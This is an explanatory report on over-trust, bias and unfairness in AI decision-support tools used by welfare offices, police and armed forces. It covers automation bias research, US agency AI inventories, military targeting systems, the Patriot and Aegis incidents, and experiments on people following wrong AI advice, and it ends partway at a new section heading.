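# Over-trust, bias and unfairness in AI systems used by governments and armed forces

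## What are over-trust, bias and unfairness, and why treat them as threat models?

Governments and armed forces use artificial intelligence to score benefit claims, search photographs for a face, sort tips for investigators, summarise documents and propose targets. In most of these uses, a caseworker, detective, analyst or officer reads the output and then acts, for example by stopping a payment, making an arrest or ordering a strike. This can harm people even when no hacker or malicious official is involved. The official may believe an output that is wrong (over-trust), or the tool may make more mistakes about some groups than about others (bias). Using the tool may also subject people to investigations and delays without good reason, which is unfair even when its outputs are correct.

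Engineers call such software a decision-support system, meaning that it gives a person information, a score or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Examples are software that shows a fraud score beside a housing-benefit claim and a face search that gives a detective a list of possible matches. A program that cuts off a payment without human review is not a decision-support system, though there is little practical difference between the two in an office where the reviewer always approves.

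### Over-trust and its opposite

Over-trust means relying on a system more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. Officers usually have good reason to trust a number-plate reader that is right 99 times in 100, but they have no reason to trust it when they can see that the number on the car differs from the number on the screen.

Much over-trust comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or lack of output, despite contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two kinds of error that result. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output. The UK Post Office scandal, which the brief presents as a notable case of automation bias, fits this description because a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful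 prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters (branch managers). The system was not AI, but the people who used it trusted its figures even though it was unlikely that so many sub-postmasters were stealing. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, a benefits clerk might approve a claim with an obvious typing error in the income figure because the software that flags problem claims did not flag it, and the claimant would then receive a tenth of what she is due.

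Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject an algorithm's advice although it is correct or more reliable than the alternative. A fire inspector shows it if she keeps to her usual round when a risk ranking has a better record of finding dangerous buildings. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and shot the aircraft down. They also point out that aversion and automation bias are not two ends of one scale. Somebody who follows every output cannot be averse to outputs, but somebody free of automation bias need not be averse either.

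Calibrated reliance lies between these failures. It means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the user can tell. A detective relies on a face-matching tool in this way when she drops a match after learning that the man was in custody on the day of the crime, and pursues another match that fits the witness statements. The idea came from research on operators of industrial machinery, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026). In that research, trust counts as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so researchers make a system more or less trustworthy and watch whether people's reliance changes with it.

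How often people agree with a system is, on its own, a poor measure of calibration. If 95 of 100 outputs are right and an official accepts 95, she may have accepted every correct output and caught all five errors, or she may have accepted all five errors and rejected five correct outputs. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers therefore often measure reliance on good and bad outputs separately. It also lists two finer measures. "Switch fraction" is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's, and "weight of advice" is how far they move towards the AI's answer. An analyst who first counts 100 vehicles, sees an AI count of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway.

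The words "as far as the user can tell" affect who is blamed for an error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a common and stricter definition, on which accepting any incorrect advice is over-reliance. That definition is easy to score in a laboratory, but in an office it would blame a clerk for accepting an error that nothing in the file could have revealed, when the fault lay with whoever chose the tool or decided what the clerk would see.

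### Four senses of "bias"

The word "bias" causes confusion because it can refer to a habit of people, as in automation bias, or a property of software, as in a biased fraud score. It has at least two other meanings in public debate.

In statistics, bias is systematic error, as opposed to random error, which balances out on average (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, US National Institute of Standards and Technology). A program that always underestimates the size of crowds by ten per cent is biased in this sense, even though it treats no group unfairly.

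In law, bias usually means discrimination. US courts distinguish disparate treatment, where a decision treats a person worse than similar people because of a trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule disproportionately harms a group with that trait. Under federal hiring guidelines, a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass a screening test, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the four-fifths threshold. Schwartz and colleagues stress that courts and regulators have no uniform measure, and that federal appeals courts disagree on whether a gap must be large in practice as well as statistically significant.

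Psychologists use "bias" to mean a mental shortcut that misleads. For example, people anchor on the first number they see and look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Automation bias is another example. Schwartz and colleagues warn that these biases are mostly unconscious, so telling people about them does not control them.

The fourth meaning is political slant, or output that favours one party or ideology, as when a chatbot summarises one side of an immigration debate more generously than the other. It has become a purchasing criterion in the United States. Political slant is a separate problem from discrimination, since a chatbot can be slanted without misjudging any benefit claimant, and a fraud score can discriminate without any political content.

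A tool is biased when its systematic errors affect some groups or kinds of case more than others. This definition combines the statistical and legal senses of bias, which makes it useful for people affected by government tools. It also covers failures that don't involve social groups, such as an object detector that works in summer but misses vehicles under snow.

### How unfairness differs from inaccuracy

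Accuracy is how often a tool is right. Two tools can make the same number of errors but differ in fairness, which depends on who bears a tool's errors and burdens and whether there is a good reason why they should. For example, two fraud tools could each wrongly flag 500 of 10,000 honest claimants. One spreads its mistakes evenly, so 5 in 100 honest people in every district face an investigation. The other makes 400 of its mistakes in a district with 2,000 of the claimants, so 20 in 100 honest people there face an investigation, compared with 1.25 in 100 elsewhere.

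A tool can also be accurate but unfair. Suppose an office uses a flawless tool to detect small overpayments, but only in neighbourhoods with many immigrants. Every flag is correct, but nobody checks people elsewhere who owe the same sums. Conversely, a lottery for tax audits treats everyone alike even though it predicts nothing. Equal results between groups don't guarantee fairness either. Schwartz and colleagues give an example from disability law, where a test can shut out an individual because of a disability even when group averages show no gap. An auditor can measure bias, but unfairness is a judgement about what the measurements mean, and the formulas that try to capture it can conflict.

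### Threat models without an attacker

A threat model is a written account of how a system could cause harm: the steps, the conditions, who is hurt and which safeguard should stop it. The practice comes from computer security. Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* traces one root to a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso that contains "attack trees", diagrams that break an attack down into the ways of carrying it out. In 1999 Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg circulated a paper inside Microsoft that sorted attacks into a scheme called STRIDE: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE* that it was the first paper to structure the search for problems so that ordinary engineers could do it, whereas earlier papers had presented experts' conclusions. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What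 is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is building, how it could fail, what they will do about it and whether they have done the job well enough.

None of those questions mentions an enemy, and the manifesto warns against focusing too much on adversaries. But researchers disagree about whether the term fits harm without an attacker. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, which some AI risks lack, and prefers "risk pathway modelling". Safety engineers have an older word, "hazard", for a potential source of harm, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) reserves "threat" for security and lists biased model output as a hazard. Other AI researchers use "threat model" more broadly.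 *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of AI agents that control physical equipment, includes a threat model in which a well-meaning user does not realise that an instruction will cause harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, define threat modelling as a structured process for mapping how AI-related risks may materialise. Their examples from AI companies all concern misuse, and this edition of the report does not cover bias.

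The dispute is mostly about terminology, because the pathway modellers also want to write down the steps from source to harm. But the absence of an attacker does change the work. Ordinary errors do not adapt when a defender closes a gap, as an attacker would, so an agency can estimate their frequency from tests and past cases. However, nothing looks wrong while the harm happens, because there is no intrusion to detect, the software runs as its makers intended, and the official is authorised to use it.

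A threat model for a benefits office might describe a fraud-detection tool that gives a tenant a high score because past investigations cluster in her postcode. The caseworker sees a red mark without reasons and, with forty files to close that day, suspends the payment, though payslips in the file disprove the suspicion. The people harmed are honest tenants in heavily investigated postcodes. The safeguard is a rule that the caseworker must read the payslips before suspending any payment. Writing out these details shows that the safeguard depends on the same person the score is likely to sway, a weakness that the statement "the tool may be biased" would hide.

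### From data to action and back

In the tenant's case, data goes into a model, the model's output appears on a screen, an official reads it and acts, the action affects the tenant, and a record of the case becomes new data. Bias and over-trust can enter at every step.

The data reflect where past investigators chose to look. Her postcode is a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected trait, such as ethnicity, that the tool does not use directly. Over-trust also starts here if the developers assume that old case files accurately show who committed fraud. The model then learns the pattern in those files, and it will usually be less accurate for people unlike those in its data. An agency that accepts the vendor's average accuracy figure will not notice this difference. On the caseworker's screen, the designer's cut-off produces a red mark for a score of 71 and nothing for a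 score of 69, so the caseworker cannot see how close the two scores were.

The official may follow the mark out of habit or haste. Officials may also show selective adherence, following an algorithm's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief. The harm from a mistake depends on the action that follows, since a letter asking for documents does far less damage than an immediate suspension. The tenant could correct the error if she learns that a score played a part, can read the language of the letter and finds help before the rent is due. Some tenants are less likely than others to meet these conditions, and an appeals officer who over-trusts the score may discount her payslips a second time.

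Finally, the office records an investigation at her address. The next official may read the entry as independent confirmation, and developers will train the next model on it. Suppose the fraud rate is 2 per cent in each of two districts, and the tool sends 300 inspections to the first and 100 to the second. Inspectors will find about six cases in the first district and two in the second. A developer who counts cases without counting inspections will conclude that the first district has three times as much fraud.

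Over-trust and bias multiply each other. For the honest people in a group, let *f* be the tool's false positive rate, the share of them whom it flags, and let *a* be the share of those wrong flags on which officials act. The share who suffer wrongful action is then

*h* = *f* × *a*.

If the tool wrongly flags 10 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of another, and officials act on half of the wrong flags in both, they wrongly act against 5 per cent of the first group and 2.5 per cent of the second. If selective adherence raises *a*, the share of wrong flags they act on, to 80 per cent for the first group, its rate of wrongful action rises to 8 per cent. That is 3.2 times the second group's rate, although the tool's error rates differ only by a factor of two. If *a* were zero for both groups, the biased tool would harm nobody by this route.

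The same reasoning applies when a tool fails to identify someone. If a tool that looks for families entitled to help misses one group more often than others, the harm happens when officials assume that a family missing from the list doesn't need help. The family may never learn that a tool was involved, so no complaint is recorded.

### Where governments use these systems now

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found more than 3,600 entries from 41 agencies for 2025, up 69 per cent in a year. About half of the Social Security Administration's uses, 17 in all, support services and benefits processing. At the Department of Justice, 170 uses support law enforcement, as do 86 at the Department of Homeland Security. The inventories count projects and don't measure how many decisions or people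 are involved. Agencies report their own uses, and where the stage is known, nearly 60 per cent had not got beyond a pilot. The inventories don't cover state and local welfare offices or police forces.

Agencies classed 445 of the uses as "high-impact", meaning that the output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. For these uses, they must give information on testing, monitoring, appeals and impact assessment. An impact assessment is a documented review, done before use, of whom a system may harm and what the agency will do about it. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of this information. The safeguards may still exist, but outsiders cannot check. Brookings also found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the high-impact class since 2024, including machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices.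 For more than half of these, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. This reason holds only to the extent that officials make their own judgements instead of relying on the output.

Public figures on intelligence work are scarcer, but the Pentagon has given some for tools that its analysts share with everyone else. GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported a senior official's remarks at a public conference that the portal had reached 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel by September 2026, and that about 500,000 used it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official that same week, so the count is uncertain by some hundreds of thousands. The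 department plans to extend the commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks.

The main American system for targeting is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes how it combines object detection in drone video with satellite imagery, intelligence, troop records and supply data; since 1 October 2026, authorised marines at every level of command can have an account. Kahn and colleagues report that Maven let an American corps with twenty staff on the system match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the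 war against Iran, or about 340 a day. Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza, and Ukraine's Delta gathers battlefield sensor data and supplies recommendations.

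## Why do officials accept wrong AI outputs?

Officials who are neither lazy nor gullible may still accept a wrong output because agreeing is quicker or because their office discourages disagreement. Kahn and colleagues group the causes of automation bias into the user's experience and confidence, the system's design, and the organisation's rules and training. Stress, workload and time pressure can make the bias stronger or weaker.

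### When the output replaces looking

A detective without a suspect has to search for evidence. If face-search software gives her a name, she can instead ask whether that man fits the crime, which is easier but steers her away from evidence about anyone else. The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* describes the same effect in a study of doctors reading X-rays. According to the researchers, an AI diagnosis prompted physicians to test that diagnosis instead of looking for original evidence, and they did not reliably filter out bad advice. These physicians had less experience of the task than the radiologists in the study and trusted the advice more.

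Officials may be even more likely to stop checking when a system reports no problem, because they have no specific finding to test. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. The equivalent in a benefits office is a claim that the system does not flag.

People who do keep looking may look selectively. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, connects automation bias with confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and remembering whatever supports an existing belief. Once the detective has a name, a blurred jacket in the video starts to resemble one that the man owns, so the match has influenced her check of it.

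### What checking costs

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats over-reliance as a strategic choice rather than an inevitable cognitive flaw. A person can accept the output, ignore it and do the task alone, or verify it. Accepting takes the least effort, so people verify only when they expect the benefit to justify the extra effort.

A simple inequality captures the idea. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the cost to the official if the error goes through, and *c* the cost to her of checking. If she considers only her own interests, checking pays when

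*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes 20 minutes, the tool is wrong in 2 out of 100 files, and checking catches half of the errors. A caseworker then spends about 33 hours checking 100 files for each error she catches. A missed error may leave a tenant without her rent money but have no consequences for the caseworker, so *L*, the caseworker's own loss from a missed error, can be small even when the harm to the tenant is large.

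This account also explains why reasons printed beside a score often fail to help. A caseworker given a list of thirty weighted variables has as much work to do as before, but a note that page 3 of the file shows a different income lets her check in seconds. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often fail to improve accuracy, and that very technical or very simple ones can increase misplaced trust among less experienced staff.

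Older experiments suggest that people also accept wrong outputs because checking them is difficult. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies in which people could both verify the automation and do the task by hand. It found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically when they had to diagnose a problem and verification was complex. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an experiment in which people sorted shapes, found that when tasks were difficult, participants sought automated help more often and were more influenced by it. Officials may therefore rely more on a tool when its output is harder for them to judge.

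### Time pressure and volume

A caseworker who must close forty files in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each. If checking an AI output takes twenty minutes, she cannot check every one, however conscientious she is, so she has to accept some without checking them fully.

Researchers disagree about how much being busy matters apart from this arithmetic. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not fix the problem. Lyell and Coiera's finding about single tasks shows that automation bias can occur without competing tasks. They attribute the bias to cognitive load, the mental effort a decision demands, which can be high in a single hard case. But few of the studies they reviewed reported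 whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* complicates both accounts. In its experiment, medical students missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong, but neither interruptions nor more complex tasks changed how often they did so. A quieter office may therefore not solve the problem. Volume could still matter, though, because a permanent backlog puts much more pressure on people than an interruption during an experiment.

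*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that operators under a heavy workload might also rely on their earlier judgement of a tool's reliability instead of tracking its current performance. This is a conjecture, because the study's participants had only one task, classifying vessels. If it is right, a police unit that tested its face search in a quiet month could keep trusting it after a new camera or software update made it worse.

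### Why a good record makes errors harder to catch

Lyell and Coiera report that aids with steady accuracy produce more automation-bias errors than aids whose accuracy varies. Romeo and Conti state this more broadly, saying that higher accuracy tends to strengthen trust and so weaken scrutiny. Steady accuracy and high accuracy are different, but a good tool usually has both. Its users check many outputs, find nothing wrong, and learn that checking is a waste of time, whereas a failure every few days would give them a reason to keep checking.

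Over-trust is most evident with very reliable machines. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of error, and people cannot sustain close attention for hours anyway. Trust can also carry over from one product to another. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system then placed the same trust in other systems that might be less capable.

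Despite the paradox, agencies still have reason to prefer more accurate tools. Suppose one tool is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and its users miss 30 per cent of the errors, so 3 wrong outputs get through. A better tool is wrong in 1 case out of 100 and its users miss 80 per cent of the errors, so on average only 0.8 get through. The better tool causes less harm overall, but it is dangerous to rely on its users as the safeguard, because they miss most of its errors.

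The few remaining errors may also cluster in one group of cases. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 10,000 claims, with 40 errors among 9,500 ordinary claims and 60 among 500 claims from people with unusual work histories. Officials see that it is right 99% of the time overall and trust it just as much on the second group, where it is wrong 12% of the time. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a similar hazard in medicine, where a usually reliable system is given a kind of case missing from its training data and makes a confident wrong prediction that a busy clinician does not question.

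### Blame, targets and instructions to defer

An official who overrides a tool and turns out to be wrong has made a personal decision against the recommendation of an approved system. A colleague who agrees with a wrong output can point to the system. Let *B*<sub>o</sub> be the blame for overriding a correct output and *B*<sub>a</sub> the blame for accepting a wrong one. An official who wants only to avoid blame will override when the chance that the output is wrong exceeds

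*B*<sub>o</sub> / (*B*<sub>o</sub> + *B*<sub>a</sub>).

An official who wants to minimise blame will weigh the risk of wrongly overriding an AI tool against the risk of wrongly accepting its output. If both mistakes attract equal blame, she will override the tool when she is more than 50 per cent sure that it is wrong. If wrongly overriding it attracts four times as much blame, she needs to be more than 80 per cent sure. She may therefore stop a payment that she believes is probably legitimate, even if she doesn't overestimate the tool's accuracy.

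In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that performance incentives and approval from superiors can make it rational for officials in public agencies to rely on automation, especially when questioning an output seems to bring them more trouble than benefit. Spatola does not count how often agencies punish officials for wrongly accepting an output or for wrongly rejecting one, so the size of the imbalance remains uncertain.

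Telling people that they are responsible may do little to offset over-trust. *Check the box!* describes an experiment with software for selecting job applicants. Participants who were told they were responsible clicked on detailed information 14.5 times on average, compared with 12.5 times in the control group. A warning that the system made errors raised the average to 22.1. The groups had only about 30 people each, whose behaviour varied widely, and those who received the warning spent less time on another part of the display. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a general reminder of responsibility gives a person no reason to think that a particular output is wrong.

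Productivity targets reward officials for working fast rather than for checking carefully, which managers mostly cannot measure. If managers set a target assuming that an AI tool saves time, a caseworker who checks its outputs as thoroughly as before will miss the target. Staff shortages add to the pressure to work fast. The Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, reports that one in four public-sector jobs was vacant in states such as Hawaii, and that Idaho's head of human resources was looking for ways to enrol people in benefits with fewer staff.

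Some procedures tell staff to defer to the system, which can be right. F/A-18 pilots, for example, must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck and manual correction makes a crash more likely (Kahn 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*). The rule covers a brief, repeated manoeuvre in which the computer is more reliable than even elite pilots. An instruction to accept fraud scores or target identifications needs similar evidence that the tool is more reliable than staff, drawn from its record on the kind of case being decided.

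### Losing the skill to check

People who rarely do a task by hand become worse at it, and so worse at noticing when a machine has done it badly. Kahn and colleagues discuss Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew's responses stalled the aircraft. Later analysts worried that automation had left pilots with too little practice for such moments. Lost skill is only part of the explanation, because the cockpit also produced so many alerts that the crew struggled to understand the situation.

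An office can lose skill faster than any individual does if it replaces its experienced staff. According to the Roosevelt Institute, when Indiana modernised its applications for Medicaid and food assistance, online forms and a call centre replaced interviews with career caseworkers. The new employees lacked the experience to evaluate complex calls. Denials rose by 50 per cent. The case shows how an agency can remove the knowledge that a later reviewer would need, but it is not a clear example of automation bias, because overload and missing documents could have produced wrong denials by themselves.

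The form of assistance may also matter. Spatola reports research in which systems that gave direct answers led to greater reliance over time than systems that supported deliberation. When such a system later gave incorrect guidance, people who relied on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. New staff may be more at risk than Air France's pilots were, because a caseworker who has used AI summaries since her first week never developed the skill to work without them.

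### What fluent language models add

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes prose that resembles a colleague's work, whereas a fraud score is visibly the product of a machine. Readers usually take confident, orderly writing as a sign that the writer understands the subject, but a model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. Federal law forbids employers from taking a cut of workers' tips, but when journalists testing New York City's chatbot for businesses asked whether this was allowed, its answer began with "yes", according to the Roosevelt Institute.

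Fluent AI output may also make readers think they understand more than they do. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work in which people given fluent AI assistance felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. An official who feels this way has little reason to open the source documents. One of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested a link with the accuracy paradox, in which generative AI is so close to accurate that users gradually stop being suspicious, although it can still make very large errors. This was one expert's comment, not a survey finding, but Bengio and colleagues give a reason to take it seriously. They found in early 2026 that leading systems could excel at difficult tasks and still fail at some that seemed simpler. A good answer to a hard legal question is therefore weak evidence that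 the model has copied a date correctly.

AI outputs are harder to check when they don't show their sources. If a model condenses a 300-page asylum file into two pages without references, the reader cannot tell which sentences come from the file, which are inferences and which are invented. To find out whether the summary omits anything important, she has to read all 300 pages. *Black Box Warning*, an article about medical uses of these models, argues that clinicians easily overlook invented statements because accepting an output without checking it takes the least effort.

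Officials may also trust an AI draft because it is laid out like an official document. In most offices, a memo with the standard headings and cautious phrases has taken somebody hours of work, so its form suggests that the writer consulted the file. A model can produce the same form without that work. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns of fluent policy proposals that rest on too little evidence of cause and effect. An agency that adopts one without checking it may base a series of measures on the same false assumption.

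The evidence that professionals follow these models is stronger than the evidence that they do so because of the prose. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed automation bias even when the model was wrong. They may have relied on the model because of its fluency, its reputation or the difficulty of the cases. An experiment that presented the same error in polished and in clumsy prose would help separate these causes.

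### Patriot and Aegis: similar machines, different habits

Air defence allows a rare comparison between organisations that use similar technology in different ways. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both detect and track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Kahn and colleagues show that the two systems' operating modes match closely. In either system, operators can identify each radar track themselves or let the software do it. They can also have the system pick out threats and leave the firing to a person, or let it fire by itself unless somebody stops it.

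The Army encouraged Patriot operators to rely on the system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Critics said that training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War also gave crews reason for confidence. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, operators learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

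During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air-defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them coalition aircraft were misclassified, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a human operator approved the engagement of a wrongly identified track. The operator had the authority to refuse, but neither doctrine nor drills had prepared him to use it. One researcher concluded that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system". Better training alone would not have corrected the classifications, however. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, attributed the incidents to a chain of human and machine failures, including unsuitable displays, software and operating protocols.

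The Navy gave its people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify a track on Aegis, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment used to request a coded friendly reply from an aircraft may be faulty, and tells crews to send other aircraft to look. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, crews must assume that the contact is an enemy, even though the equipment may be at fault.

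Because the machines work in similar ways, the comparison is good evidence that doctrine and training affect how much people rely on them. It is much weaker evidence that the Navy's approach is safer, because the services' missions differ, the documents are eleven years apart, and there have been too few disasters to calculate an accident rate.

### The USS Vincennes

The Navy's preference for human judgement did not prevent the worst of these disasters. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian vessels when it detected Iran Air Flight 655. Intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

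*What is Human in Judgment?* says the Aegis crew rejected the system's correct output, but Kahn and colleagues write more cautiously that the crew "did not seem to recognize" the information. If the sailors saw the correct reading and disbelieved it, they needed more confidence in the system. If they did not take it in because they were under attack and expected an enemy, more confidence would not have helped unless somebody had read the display aloud or asked for a second look. The Patriot operators needed less confidence in their system, because they trusted a display that was wrong.

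## How often do people over-trust AI in experiments?

The Patriot and Vincennes incidents show that crews can trust a system too much or too little, but a few disasters cannot show how often this happens. Experiments can measure the frequency because researchers decide in advance which outputs will be wrong and then observe how many people respond to them. Only about 5 per cent of Dutch civil servants followed a doubtful AI score when judging a teacher, whereas people in a simulation of decisions to kill changed their decisions in most cases when a robot objected at random. Much of this difference probably reflects what the researchers counted and how easily participants could check the advice.

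### Friend or enemy aircraft

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. The participants came from nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, with 1,000 from each. They practised five times and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then completed ten harder rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at an aircraft with some features hidden. After answering, they usually saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was correct, and whether its source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

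People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overestimate what they understand. On this view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little over-trust it, and people who know a lot are more selective. The peak falls near the average score, so the typical adult is among those who know a little. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is based on a small group, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

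The curve measures the AI's influence rather than over-trust, however, because people who correct an error thanks to the AI are counted the same as people it misleads. Participants had averaged 53 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

A closer measure of over-trust is the share of changed answers that fixed an error instead of creating one. Among people who scored below 60 per cent during practice, this share rose from about 50 per cent for those with little AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot. When the AI and the human analyst had both been extensively tested, people changed their answers most often for the analyst, but when both were still in testing, they did so most often for the AI.

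### West Point cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted a response as automation bias when a participant switched to the AI's wrong answer in one of the five easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to check the advice. Cadets did this in 3.9 per cent of trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592).

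Those percentages understate how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it. The totals of 516 and 1,592 roughly match the number of easy rounds with any AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. The paper's regression, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI, uses only 870 trials in which the AI was wrong. In that model, the estimated chance of following the wrong advice is 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. These rates are about double the earlier percentages because the AI was wrong in about half of the trials.

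Even the higher figures include people who had made the same mistake before they saw the advice. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easy rounds were about as accurate, wrong advice from the AI misled cadets in roughly 11 per cent of the cases where they had started out right, and civilians in roughly 35 per cent. These figures are only approximate because the practice rounds had no time limit.

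| Trials counted | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials with wrong AI advice after a correct first answer (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |

The same problem affects the paper's figures for algorithm aversion, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. Kahn and colleagues counted every failure to switch after correct advice as a rejection, and concluded that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. Correct advice appeared in only about half of the trials, so if all of these were real rejections, a rate of 45 per cent of all trials would mean that people rejected correct advice nine times in ten. More likely, many had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate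 distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer. The near-identical rates may also hide a real difference between cadets and civilians, because the group that is right more often at the start has fewer reasons to switch.

The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested a source was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the source had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, whereas the civilians' rates were almost equal (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Taking account of testing is part of calibrated reliance, but in this experiment the description of a source's testing did not indicate its accuracy, because the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right or wrong in both cases.

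It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI, but they did not test either explanation. Knowledge of AI did not significantly predict errors in their regression, so it probably does not explain the gap by itself. However, a linear model could miss a pattern in which errors peak at moderate levels of knowledge. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American institution and 72 per cent were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43 per cent were men.

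The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay does not matter because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but willingness to take advice from an AI could well have changed over those three years, as chatbots became common. Cadets also have different experience from serving officers and work under different pressures. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

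### A low score for a good teacher

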